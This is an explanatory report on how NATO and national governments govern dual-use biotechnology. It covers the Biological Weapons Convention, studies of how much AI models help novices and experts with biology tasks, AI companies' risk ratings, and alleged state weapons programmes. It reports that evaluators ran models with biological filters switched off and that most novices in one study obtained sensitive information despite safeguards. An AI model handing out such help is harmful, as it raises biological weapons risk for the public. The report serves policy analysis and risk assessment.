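# How NATO and national defence bodies govern dual-use biotechnology, including AI and synthetic biology

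## Biotechnology, dual use and how NATO makes decisions

Biotechnology is the use of living cells, parts of cells and biological processes to make things such as antibiotics, vaccines, industrial enzymes and fuels. Some of the same knowledge can help a government or a terrorist group make biological weapons, which use microbes or toxins to harm people, livestock or crops. The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), a military alliance of 32 European and North American countries, deals with both uses. Its members want better medicines, sensors and materials for their armed forces, as well as protection against biological attack.

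NATO regulates very little dual-use biotechnology. Its member governments, which it calls Allies, license the laboratories, write the safety rules and control most of the public money. The alliance can agree common positions, tell its members which military capabilities it needs from them, and pay for a modest amount of work through its own programmes.

### Engineering with living things

Synthetic biology is the part of biotechnology that uses engineering methods to design, build and alter genetic material, organisms and other biological systems. NATO's *Synthetic Biology*, a discussion paper for the alliance's first biotechnology conference, describes control over living systems as the field's promise and predictability as still increasing. Cells are complicated, and a first design often fails.

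Researchers therefore work in a design-build-test-learn cycle. They design a change to an organism's DNA, usually on a computer. They build it, often by ordering the DNA from a specialist manufacturer, and put it into a cell. Then they test whether the cell does what they wanted, and learn from the measurements what to change in the next design. A project may repeat the cycle many times. Automation speeds up each round, and AI can reduce the number of failed designs a laboratory has to build. A government might place controls at several points in the cycle, such as on design software, DNA orders, the laboratory or the data it produces.

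Two kinds of AI are used in this work. Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from text. They answer questions, explain methods, write code and plan projects. Biological design tools learn from biological data, such as DNA sequences and protein structures, and predict or propose biological parts. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. Other tools propose proteins that do not occur in nature. Roughly speaking, a language model can supply knowledge its user lacks, while a design tool is most useful to someone who can already build and test what it proposes. This distinction is weakening because a language model can now operate a design tool for its user.

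Policy documents call this merging of AI and biotechnology "convergence". In *BIO PLUS X*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Brockmann, Bauer and Boulanin (2019) found no agreed definition of the term and treated convergence as a matter of degree.

### Two meanings of dual use

In NATO's innovation programmes, "dual-use" means that a technology has both a civilian and a military market. For example, engineers have altered yeast and bacteria to turn plant sugar into substitutes for diesel or jet fuel. A haulage firm could buy such a fuel, and so could an army that wants to send out fewer fuel convoys. Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, used the term in this sense in a speech to the alliance's biotechnology conference (NATO, 2025). He credited DIANA, NATO's accelerator for start-ups, with fostering dual-use biotechnologies, and said it had funded 28 biotechnology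 companies over two years.

In arms control, the term "dual use" is a warning. Teaching material from EUNPDC, a European Union network of research institutes on disarmament, describes life science research as dual use because people could misuse some of its beneficial discoveries. For example, redesigning a microbe and growing it in quantity are general skills that can produce harmless fuel-making yeast, but a weapons programme could also use them.

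Officials who understand "dual use" in the market sense will look for ways to fund a technology and speed up its development, while those who understand it in the weapons sense will ask who else could get hold of it. NATO needs both kinds of official, and its documents use "dual use" for both concerns.

### What the Biological Weapons Convention forbids

The main international law on the subject is the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. It bans states from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or transferring biological weapons, whereas the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned only their use. The United Nations disarmament office (UNODA) lists 189 member states in its overview, *Biological Weapons Convention*.

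The treaty bans microbes according to their intended use and has no list of forbidden ones. The public text of NATO's 2024 biotechnology strategy restates the rule that the ban covers biological agents and toxins, whatever their origin, of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The ban also covers equipment and means of delivery designed to use them for hostile ends. A laboratory may therefore keep a dangerous bacterium to test a vaccine, but not to make a weapon. Keeping far more than vaccine work could need would be evidence that the bacterium was meant for a weapon.

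The Biological Weapons Convention defines what it bans by purpose, so it can cover new technologies without amendment. *The INTENT Framework* (2025), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that also works on biological threats, points out that the ban already covers a pathogen designed with AI for hostile use. However, intent is hard to prove, and states can disagree about when an agent counts as a weapon. NATO's strategy also warns that potential adversaries may question whether the treaty fully covers some emerging uses of biotechnology.

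Proof would be easier to get with inspectors, but the BWC has none. It also has no international organisation to run it, only a small support office in Geneva. That office, the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2025), reports having four staff members, up from three after a decision in 2022. According to NTI's *The Next 50 Years* (2025), the unit has about $2.1 million a year. The body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons, which does send out inspectors, had roughly $94 million for 2025.

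The BWC instead offers an annual exchange of information. States report on their laboratories and biological defence programmes, disease outbreaks, relevant laws, past weapons or defence work, and vaccine factories. The most states to report in a single year was 113, about three-fifths of the membership, according to the Support Unit. No inspector checks the reports. A state that suspects a breach can consult the other government or ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but any of the council's five permanent members can veto an investigation. Since 2023 a working group of member states has been negotiating ways to strengthen the treaty, including verification. It had five negotiating days left after its August 2026 session, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), and is due to report to a review conference in 2027.

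Even inspectors could find it hard to tell defensive research from a weapons programme. A military laboratory testing a new detector or vaccine against a dangerous microbe needs the microbe, knowledge of how it behaves, and staff who can handle it safely. A weapons programme needs much the same. Brockmann and colleagues write that a state can gain the capability for biological weapons from legitimate biodefence, life science research or industrial production, and that the processes and knowledge behind each are often difficult to tell apart. They also reproduce a list of trends by the biosecurity scholar Filippa Lentzos, which includes a growing grey area between permitted defensive work and banned offensive work. Outsiders have to infer the purpose of the work from its scale, its secrecy, and whether the stated aim explains it.

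This ambiguity has political uses. At the 2025 conference, Rutte accused Russia of covert biological research and spoke of its "biological weapons programme". In its strategy, NATO accuses Russia of spreading disinformation about biological and chemical weapons, including during its war against Ukraine. Without inspections, governments must rely on intelligence and on whatever each side chooses to publish.

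### Consensus, strategies and targets

NATO takes all its decisions by consensus (NATO, *The consultation process and Article 4*, 2025). Governments consult, without voting, until they have a text that each can accept. The rule applies to every committee, from the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's principal political body, downwards (NATO, 2023). The founding treaty of 1949 does not mention it, and a memo by the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI, 2024) describes it as a set of practices that developed in the absence of any voting procedure. Some US senators proposed abolishing the rule in 2003, after a dispute over the war in Iraq, but did not succeed.

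NATO also has a shortcut called the "silence procedure", in which officials circulate a draft and treat it as adopted if no government objects. If one does, the draft goes no further. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, counts the procedure as a way of deciding "without a clean consensus", since a government with doubts can stay quiet.

One reluctant government can therefore block or soften a common rule on biotechnology. A country may object because it fears for its industry, because its own law on genetics is stricter, or because it thinks a military alliance should have no role in the matter. This process is likely to produce fairly general wording, and the 2024 strategy contains a good deal of it.

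A NATO strategy is a political commitment, not a law. Ministers adopt it, but national parliaments do not ratify it and no court enforces it. The biotechnology strategy, including its six Principles of Responsible Use, does not change members' existing legal obligations. Under the strategy, Allies are to invest more in biotechnology for defence production "on a voluntary basis". The Rapid Adoption Action Plan, which heads of state and government endorsed in June 2025, is similar. A NATO briefing paper (2025) describes it as a political commitment with pilot projects. The plan aims for members to bring new technology into service within 24 months at most. A government that misses the deadline breaks no law, though it may have to explain the delay.

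Capability targets put more pressure on members. Each target is a military capability that NATO asks a particular member to provide, set through a four-year planning cycle. According to NATO (2025), a committee of the members first agrees what kinds of operation the alliance should be able to conduct, and how many. NATO's two strategic commands then work out what forces and equipment this requires and divide the total among the members, on the principle that each carries a fair share. Each member receives a package of targets with priorities and dates.

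At this point the members relax the usual veto and approve each package by "consensus minus one", so a country cannot block its own targets if all the others agree. Defence ministers then adopt the packages and commit to including them in national plans. Every two years, each government answers a detailed survey about its forces and spending. NATO staff assess the answers, and the other members review the assessment.

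NATO cannot compel a government to meet its targets, but comparison with other allies can put considerable pressure on it. The German Federal Government's *Germany takes on more responsibility* describes the newest targets as an international commitment and uses them as the basis for an increase to around 460,000 soldiers, including reserves.

Biotechnology has had a small part in NATO's capability targets so far. The 2024 strategy lists capability targets as one way to improve defence against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. But the top priorities NATO names for the targets ministers agreed in June 2025 are air and missile defence, long-range weapons, logistics and large land formations. The targets are also limited in what they cover. A target might oblige a country to field a unit that can identify a biological agent, but it would not change the safety rules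 at that country's universities.

### Who holds which powers

National governments set those rules. Article IV of the BWC requires each member state to take the measures needed to prohibit and prevent biological weapons on its territory and anywhere else under its control. Each government decides how to divide the work among its ministries, and practice varies. In Britain, for example, the Health and Safety Executive, which answers to the Department for Work and Pensions, regulates laboratory work with dangerous microbes. The table shows the usual pattern.

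| Body | Main powers over biotechnology | Example |
|---|---|---|
| NATO | Common principles, military requirements, joint research, its own start-up programmes | The 2024 strategy |
| Defence ministries | Biodefence research, military medicine, the purchase and use of equipment | The German armed forces' Institute of Microbiology |
| Health and agriculture ministries | Disease surveillance, approval of medicines, rules for work with dangerous pathogens | The US health and agriculture departments, which jointly regulate laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins |
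| Science ministries | Civilian research funding and the conditions attached to it | Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| Trade or economy ministries | Export licences for sensitive equipment, materials and know-how | Germany's economics ministry, through its export control office |

Defence ministries send staff to most of NATO's meetings on dual-use biotechnology, but they hold only some of the relevant powers. A defence minister can agree in Brussels that Allies should keep sensitive biological data from adversaries. If a hospital or university holds the data, a different minister has to carry out the agreement at home, and may have had no part in making it.

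NATO's medical work is divided in the same way, with NATO supplying the framework and its members supplying the doctors, hospitals and budgets. In November 2026, the heads of the members' military medical services met in Brussels and discussed topics including emerging biosecurity risks. The Brussels Times' *NATO debates Ukraine war lessons and urgent gaps in global biosecurity* (2026) reports that they also reviewed how Allies were carrying out a NATO medical support action plan at national level.

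### From priority to strategy

In 2019, NATO named biotechnology and human enhancement as one of its priority "emerging and disruptive technologies", the fields in which it most wants to keep up. Human enhancement means using interventions such as exoskeletons or anti-fatigue drugs to exceed normal human limits. NATO governs biotechnology and human enhancement together, so the same policy covers gene synthesis and powered leg braces.

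Defence ministers adopted the strategy in February 2024, and NATO released a public version on 12 April. In its announcement, NATO (2024) called it the first international strategy on the responsible development and use of these technologies and said that expert research on the opportunities and problems would begin in the following months.

Belgium hosted the first NATO Biotechnology Conference, which followed in Brussels on 28 October 2025. More than 300 people attended, according to UK Defence Journal's *NATO warns against losing biotech edge to China and Russia*. The programme from NATO (2025) shows how much the alliance relies on national bodies for expertise. Officials from Britain's science ministry helped lead the session on synthetic biology, and a specialist from the German armed forces' microbiology institute helped lead the one on weapons proliferation and detection. The organisers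 aimed to build a network, improve understanding and "begin to establish priority applications for defence". Twenty months after ministers adopted the strategy, NATO was still at an early stage of choosing what to use biotechnology for.

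## What AI adds to biological risk, and how defence analysts judge it

AI could add to biological risk by spreading existing knowledge to more people, for example when a student uses a chatbot to learn a standard laboratory method. It could also extend what experts can do, for example when they use a design tool to create a useful protein that does not occur in nature. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports that more than 50 specialists, meeting in Washington in June 2025, described these effects as lowering barriers and raising the ceiling.

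The difference affects whom a defence ministry needs to watch. If AI mainly lowers barriers, more people might attempt an attack, though most of them have little money and no laboratory. If it mainly raises the ceiling, the ministry needs to watch those who already have money and laboratories, above all governments. Evidence that strongly supports one claim may do little to support the other.

Some of the early alarm came from an experiment in chemistry. In 2022 researchers took an AI program for finding medicines, which normally avoids toxic molecules, and changed it to search for them. It produced 40,000 candidates. Donaldson (2024), in *Sounding the alarm on AI-enhanced bioweapons*, notes that they included a known nerve agent and new compounds that the program predicted would be even more toxic. But nobody made the new compounds, and the experiment involved no living organism. Studies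 from 2025 and 2026 are much more informative about biology.

### What AI does for beginners

Researchers call the help a person gets from AI "uplift". They usually measure it by comparing people who use AI with people who can search the internet but cannot use AI, so the result shows what AI adds beyond internet search.

In the simplest tests, examiners put hard questions to a model, with no human user involved, and compare its answers with those of experts. One such test covers how to fix virology experiments that have gone wrong. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an American group that evaluates AI systems. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, tested an unreleased OpenAI model in April 2026 and found that it beat every human expert score on its knowledge tests. GPT-5.6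 Sol, which OpenAI released to selected organisations that June, set new records on three of four knowledge tests, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

SecureBio ran both assessments with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off, so the scores show what the models could do, not what an ordinary customer could get from them. Even so, chatbots very likely now contain enough biological knowledge to matter for biological risk, though whether a beginner can use it is a separate question.

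In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices with dual-use biology tasks done on a computer. Of the 57 novices they recruited, ten came from fields such as English and philosophy and alternated between working with and without AI over two months. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one long task, either with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest tasks.

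Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it, with a plausible range of 2.6 to 6.9 times. Novices with AI also beat the experts on three of the four tests both groups took. This comparison needs care because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use AI. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices had not learned to use them fully. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty obtaining sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

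The best evidence on how AI affects novices' laboratory work comes from Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Together the tasks resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but they used a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Staff gave safety training and told participants what to achieve, but not how. The AI models had their safety filters switched off, and the people who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

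Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells, with 69% succeeding compared with 55%, though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, more of the AI group had reached 21 of them. Pooling all the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from about a quarter less likely to 2.6 times as likely.

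The trial makes a very large effect from mid-2025 models unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence that AI made no difference. The researchers had designed the trial expecting far more people to finish. With so few successes, it had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Experts and skilled forecasters also overestimated how many would finish, predicting 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group.

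Part of the explanation is that the models often got details wrong, and beginners would struggle to notice. When helping participants assemble DNA, the models frequently gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a hand movement is easier to copy from a video than from text. Between weeks two and eight, the AI users became less confident in AI, while the people who could not use it became more confident that it would have helped.

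Scientists normally learn to grow cells from a colleague in the lab, and the researchers had expected novices to struggle with it. More than half of the internet group succeeded, which should worry people who rely on hands-on skill as a barrier to misuse.

The trial also left out much of what an attacker would have to do. The researchers supplied a working laboratory and all the materials. Participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project. Nobody had to produce anything in quantity, store it or deliver it. Success in the trial would therefore fall well short of making a weapon. But Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that advanced models could do.

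The US government's Los Alamos National Laboratory made a similar comparison in a pilot study of ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. The results showed some sign of a benefit, but ten people are too few to measure one.

Both laboratory studies are already dated. Active Site's participants had GPT-5 only for roughly the last two weeks of the trial, and OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.2. Research generally lags behind the models in this way. One specialist at the Washington meeting pointed out that research influencing policy in 2025 had appeared in 2024 and tested models built in 2022. Better models should make fewer of the errors that held Active Site's novices back, so a repeat of the trial today could well find a larger effect, though no one knows how much larger.

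### What AI does for experts

No published trial appears to have compared how trained scientists perform laboratory work with and without AI. This gap matters because experts can spot a model's mistakes and ask it better questions, so they may gain more from it than beginners do.

Some trials have compared experts' written plans. In a 2026 trial by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, PhD-level biologists with AI scored 0.64 out of 1, while those with only the internet scored 0.37. Even the best plans were not fully workable. Completing an experiment also takes much more than writing a plan, as the Active Site trial showed for novices.

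Other evidence comes from demonstrations in which a model works on a scientific problem. OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, tested whether GPT-5 could improve a routine procedure for copying DNA. Over several rounds, the model proposed changes, learned from the laboratory results and found a new mechanism that made the procedure 79 times as efficient. That is impressive for one step, but a research project using the step would not necessarily go 79 times faster. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* describes a further stage, in which OpenAI and Ginkgo connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory to improve a method of making proteins without living cells. The results were measurable, but the limitations were significant.

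On 24 November 2026, OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, a job that has usually required specialised biological AI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports laboratory evidence that designs bound to all five of their intended targets. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) that 35 of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory, or about 11%, bound their targets.

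The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design tool, reported a rate of 19%, but the two figures come from separate experiments, so the comparison is rough. GPT-6.2 designed only the three-dimensional shapes, while specialised models supplied the protein sequences and selected which candidates to test. In a second experiment, the models redesigned parts of existing antibodies, and about two-thirds or more of the new versions still bound. On a computer test of protein design, OpenAI's newest internal model scored 43.7% against RFdiffusion's 27.8%, but laboratory work has not yet confirmed that lead.

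Binding is an early step in making a medicine, and a protein that binds to its target in a test tube may still fail in the body. None of these results concern harmful proteins. They matter for security because they show that a general-purpose model can now do much of a specialist tool's work. SecureBio had seen signs of this in June, when GPT-5.6 Sol did very well at running protein-design software and at rebuilding published biological AI tools. Tools that extend what experts can do may therefore become available to people with much less training.

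Designing a whole virus is harder than designing a protein, because many parts have to work together inside a living host. Researchers have used AI to help design bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. Predictions about other viruses are less dependable. *Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons* (2025) tested AI models that predict how viral proteins interact. The models performed poorly on viruses unlike those in their training data, or where data were scarce, which are the conditions someone designing a truly new pathogen would face.

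AI also remains unreliable at planning experiments. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) uses simulations of real laboratories to test whether models can plan their own experiments. The tasks do not test weapons work. In November 2026, the strongest model averaged less than 50 points out of 100. The most common experimental error by Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models tested, was accepting an explanation without running the experiment that could have ruled it out. Human experts can supply the missing judgement, which is another reason to expect AI to help them first.

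### How AI companies rate their own models

AI companies have to decide how dangerous a model is before they release it, and their ratings reflect the same two concerns. OpenAI's internal risk policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two main levels. In biology, a model is "High" if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and "Critical" if it could enable an expert to create a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI first treated a product as High in biology in July 2025, when it released its ChatGPT agent.

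In May 2025, Anthropic applied ASL-3, the third of its ascending safety levels, to Claude Opus 4. In the company's own trials, the model had given novices notable help with plans for acquiring biological weapons, and Zhang and colleagues report that this contributed to the decision. They note that earlier company trials were very small, with perhaps eight to ten participants.

Both companies described these decisions as precautions, taken because they could no longer rule out that a model had crossed the threshold. A High rating is therefore a reason for stronger safeguards, not proof that a novice could build a weapon with the model's help. Safeguards can include closer monitoring, human review of suspicious requests and limits on who may use the model. OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind, its specialised model for life science research, only to organisations that qualify for a trusted-access programme,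 which it opened worldwide in September 2026.

OpenAI rates each model separately for each type of danger. It judged, for example, that GPT-5.6 did not reach the Critical level in cybersecurity or the High level in the ability to improve AI itself. The company writes the definitions, runs many of the tests and makes the final decision about its own product. Outside groups such as SecureBio can check a model's capabilities, but they cannot set the thresholds for each rating.

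RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* describes a 2025 workshop in Paris, held with about 25 experts because scientists and policymakers do not fully understand what advanced AI models can do in biology or the greatest harm they might enable.

### Threat as capability plus intent

Defence analysts use "threat" more narrowly than AI companies do, to mean someone with both the capability and the intent to do harm. A country with excellent laboratories but no wish to use biological weapons is not a threat, and neither is a terrorist who wants such a weapon but has no hope of making one. Tests of AI models measure only part of capability, and not intent.

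In March 2026 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory that also works on biological defence, applied this reasoning at a two-day workshop. In *Biosecurity 2026*, Buchanan, Graham and colleagues (2026) summarise the discussion among military, policy, academic and technical specialists. The summary contains informed opinion, not new experiments, and doesn't attribute arguments to named participants. Buchanan and colleagues write that the field has a "clearer sense of risk and danger than of extant threat", meaning that specialists can describe what might go wrong better than they can identify who is preparing to cause it.

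The participants thought the danger of bioterrorism had been low for 30 years, with exceptions such as the anthrax letters of 2001. They attributed this mostly to a lack of intent. Terrorists usually want a dramatic attack that people will immediately connect with their cause. A bomb suits this better than a disease, which spreads slowly and may look natural. Some large, well-funded groups probably could develop a biological weapon, or learn to, but almost none want one.

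Small apocalyptic groups are different, because some are willing to kill without a political aim. The best-known example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995. But participants judged such groups too few and too small to have the resources for a biological weapon. One participant argued that only one such group, the Rajneeshee movement in Oregon in 1984, had ever carried out a successful biological attack.

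They did not expect AI to change this soon. A group that makes a biological agent must also store, transport and deliver it, and each stage needs its own skills. Emerging technologies can help with some of these skills but cannot replace them all. Most participants thought that the same technologies were, on balance, good for American security because they speed up the development of vaccines and treatments.

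In other sessions, workshop participants were more worried about AI. They warned that it could lower barriers, shorten the cycle of design and testing, and help hostile users improve biological agents. They also saw an imbalance between attack and defence, because a pathogen can copy itself and spread, while a vaccine has to be manufactured and given to one person at a time. These concerns are compatible with the view that small groups would struggle, since states are best placed to exploit the imbalance.

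### Alarm, doubt and newer evidence

Other writers have been more alarmed. In February 2024, Donaldson, writing for the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, described AI-enhanced biological weapons as an existential risk. Her evidence included an exercise in which students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spent an hour using chatbots, which suggested possible pandemic pathogens and ways to obtain them. Later tests support her belief that chatbots would spread specialist knowledge. But she passed quickly over the steps between having information and having a weapon, and the Active Site trial shows how much can go wrong in those steps. Her fear of weapons aimed at particular ethnic groups remains speculative.

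*Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons* is also pessimistic. It argues that attempts to hold the technology back will fail and that "resilience is the only viable defense", meaning a faster response to outbreaks. The urgency of that argument is slightly at odds with the paper's own experiments, in which the relevant AI models were weak at predicting unfamiliar viruses. However, a faster response would also help against a natural epidemic, so the case for it does not depend on AI.

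Kathleen Vogel of Arizona State University is one of the sceptics. In an article for the Finnish think tank Centrum Balticum, she accepts that AI could become a concern for weapons development but calls that possibility "distant". Past weapons programmes depended on tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people acquire by practice and cannot easily write down. AI learns from what people have recorded, so she thinks it is of little help with these skills.

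Newer evidence has weakened the sceptical case without overturning it. Models now outscore the experts on written tests, run design software and improve real laboratory procedures. Many novices managed to grow cells, a standard example of a skill said to need a teacher. But none of these studies tested large-scale production, storage or delivery, and much of the Livermore argument depends on those steps. The workshop's judgement about small groups therefore still looks reasonable in December 2026, though its participants had not seen GPT-5.6 or GPT-6.2, and it should be reviewed as models improve. There is less reason for confidence about skilled teams with money and laboratories, because they had fewer obstacles left to overcome, even though AI removes fewer of them.

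Defence planners could therefore either overestimate or underestimate the risk. The specialists in Washington advised against assuming that a model's impressive answers will translate into real-world capability, but they were equally wary of assuming that today's obstacles will last. A ministry can respond by spending first on measures that are useful either way, such as disease surveillance. Most of the experts at that meeting favoured several layers of defence for the same reason.

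### What NATO and the United States allege about other states

States have the laboratories, staff and money that terrorists lack, so judging the threat from a state depends even more on its intent. The Livermore participants started from the US government's public assessments, chiefly the State Department's annual reports on arms control compliance and the intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment. The table gives their view of the four countries that most concern Washington.

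| Country | Capability to develop biological weapons | Stockpile | Intent to use them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Almost certain | Probably significant | Unclear |
| North Korea | Almost certain | Probably significant | Probably would use them against South Korea in a large war |
| China | Almost certain | Unknown | Unclear |
| Iran | Almost certain | Probably none | Unclear |

Only North Korea clearly meets both parts of the definition. The participants reasoned that biological weapons could help it make up for weaker conventional forces. They thought any account of when or why the other three countries might use such weapons was largely guesswork.

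NATO's public accusations are less detailed. Besides alleging a Russian weapons programme at the 2025 biotechnology conference, Mark Rutte said that Russia wanted tools it could use against its adversaries. According to NATO's text of the speech, he said that China had made rapid advances in gene editing and synthetic biology "for military and dual-use applications", and that it was using supply chains and export restrictions to gain leverage. He put China's public spending on biotechnology research at no less than $3 billion in 2023. He did not accuse China of having biological weapons, and NATO's own members also pursue military uses of biotechnology. He mentioned North Korea and Iran only as partners of Russia and China, and made no biological allegation against them.

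He offered no supporting evidence in the speech, and there is little elsewhere that outsiders can check. Some of the Livermore participants were sceptical about the scale of the threat for this reason. Buchanan and colleagues record several explanations for the shortage of evidence, including that weapons research overlaps with defensive research and that governments hide weapons programmes especially carefully. Even a confirmed programme would be hard to assess, because countries do not use the weapons in war and tests imitate real conditions poorly. Governments that make accusations also keep their intelligence secret, since publishing it could expose how they obtained it. One participant thought the State Department's reporting on chemical weapons showed how to give the public more detail without revealing secrets.

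History gives some reason to suspect Russia. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran a very large weapons programme, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. A treaty member can therefore cheat on a large scale for years, though this history does not establish what weapons Russia has today.

Participants also disagreed about why states have not used biological weapons in modern conflicts. Some thought that military planners had never worked out what the weapons were for, or saw a mass-casualty attack as too likely to escalate. A government might then prefer a smaller, more targeted attack. The scenarios they discussed included microbes that spoil military fuel and illnesses that disable troops without killing them, but they stressed that all of these were highly speculative. The older American and Soviet programmes had concentrated on destroying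 crops and livestock, and participants generally saw food supplies as the traditional main target of state programmes.

All four governments belong to the Biological Weapons Convention and deny having biological weapons. Russia in turn accuses the United States and its partners of running weapons work in laboratories abroad. Vogel notes that no concrete evidence confirms this. Some participants at Livermore worried that repeated Russian and Chinese claims about secret American weapons might weaken the taboo against biological weapons by making them seem more normal. This worried them more than whether anyone believed the claims.

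The workshop examined China's denial most closely. In a 2020 defence paper, Beijing said it had no interest in offensive biological weapons and was concentrating on defence, particularly of its food supply. Participants said it had made no public statement on the subject since. Some thought the silence could point to new secret programmes, but it could equally mean that China's policy had not changed.

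## How NATO gathers scientific advice on biotechnology

NATO employs almost no biologists. Most of what its committees know about biotechnology comes from scientists who work for governments, universities or companies and advise the alliance part-time. Their advice reaches NATO through a research network, published forecasts, advisory groups, headquarters staff, conferences and workshops. These channels have produced many descriptions of what biotechnology might do, but it is hard to trace their advice to decisions by member states.

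### The research network and its medical panel

The largest channel is the Science and Technology Organization (STO), through which national defence scientists do joint research. NATO's *Innovation and technology* (2026) puts the STO's network at more than 6,000 active scientists. NATO's chief scientist leads the STO's work and advises the alliance's leaders. According to NATO, the North Atlantic Council appointed Steen Søndergaard to the post, which he has held since 1 July 2025.

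Biotechnology falls mainly to the STO's Human Factors and Medicine (HFM) panel, which also covers subjects such as casualty care and training. Governments nominate its members, who choose topics and set up temporary teams. An exploratory team typically spends up to a year deciding whether a subject deserves research. A task group may then work on it for about three years. The panel can use a small specialist team for narrower or more urgent questions.

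Each country pays for its own participants, so a topic goes ahead only if several governments care enough to lend people to it. Those people must fit the work around their ordinary jobs. This arrangement keeps the STO cheap and gives it access to laboratories that NATO could not afford, but it also means that NATO headquarters cannot order a national laboratory to study a new biological risk.

The panel's work includes HFM-ST-335, a specialist team's report on biotechnology, human enhancement and human augmentation. It covers both research and policy and, like NATO's 2024 strategy, treats biotechnology and enhancement as one field. Such reports go mainly to defence research staff and military medical services. Governments do not have to accept or respond to the reports' recommendations.

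The same institutions often write and use the advice. The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI), for example, contributed to the STO's latest forecast and led the session on human enhancement at NATO's 2025 biotechnology conference. FFI's *Synthetic biology and biotechnology for military medicine and chemical and biological defence*, a survey of possible future capabilities, draws on open literature and NATO reports. This overlap helps Norway and NATO share knowledge quickly, but when a Norwegian report and a NATO report agree, they may not be independent evidence.

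### The Science and Technology Trends reports

The STO's best-known product is a forecast of how science will affect the alliance over the next 20 years. The newest edition, *Science and Technology Macro Trends 2025–2045*, appeared in April 2025 and is intended mainly for senior leaders. Its public volume describes six broad trends, including a "biotechnology revolution". A second, classified volume advises NATO's leaders on the technology that future forces will need.

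To prepare the forecast, the chief scientist's office surveyed the STO's experts several times, reviewed the organisation's research, and held two workshops in 2024, one of them for younger participants. Staff also analysed national strategies and think tank reports, partly with AI tools. The forecast is advisory and carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the official position of NATO or any government.

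In the biotechnology chapter, NATO STO expects synthetic biology to drive the next technological revolution and to disrupt civilian and military life within 20 years. It sees early military uses for biosensors in treating casualties and detecting hazardous agents. It recommends global standards for laboratory safety, more money for biological defence, and international research that protects sensitive work.

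The most useful part of the chapter is about climate change, which rarely comes up in the debate about AI and biological weapons. Soldiers cannot wear today's protective equipment in extreme heat. Changing temperatures make decontamination harder to plan, and less predictable weather makes it harder to forecast where an airborne agent will drift. NATO STO concludes that current CBRN defences suit "an environment that no longer exists". A defence ministry could respond by testing its suits and decontamination procedures at higher temperatures.

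The chapter is weaker on who might make biological weapons. NATO STO expects that future weapons will probably not need the backing of a powerful state or large organisation, and it cites commentators who can easily imagine homemade weapons becoming common, but it gives no probabilities. The forecast came out before the Active Site trial and the Livermore workshop, which both gave reasons to doubt that amateurs could manage the practical work. Someone who relied on this chapter alone to set budgets would probably worry too much about amateurs.

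Some of its numbers also need checking. According to a highlighted figure, the United States and the European Union hold 90% of the world's biotechnology patents, while the text puts China's share at 10%. That leaves none for Japan or Britain, which the chapter describes as strong in the field.

Another criticism, made in the Defence Horizon Journal essay *A Critical View Of NATO's Science And Technology Trends 2025–2045*, is that the forecast acknowledges harmful uses of synthetic biology without discussing informed consent in any depth. This is largely fair. NATO STO does mention that the long-term effects of brain implants are unknown and that enhancing some soldiers could damage a unit's cohesion. But it does not discuss how freely a soldier can refuse an enhancement that a commander wants, which is a central problem for armed forces.

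NATO officials used the forecast to prepare the synthetic biology session for the 2025 conference. NATO's background paper repeated the chapter's three main judgements word for word and added a list of questions for participants. It included no newer evidence, although AI models had improved considerably since the STO did its research in 2024.

### Outside advisers and the missing Experts Group

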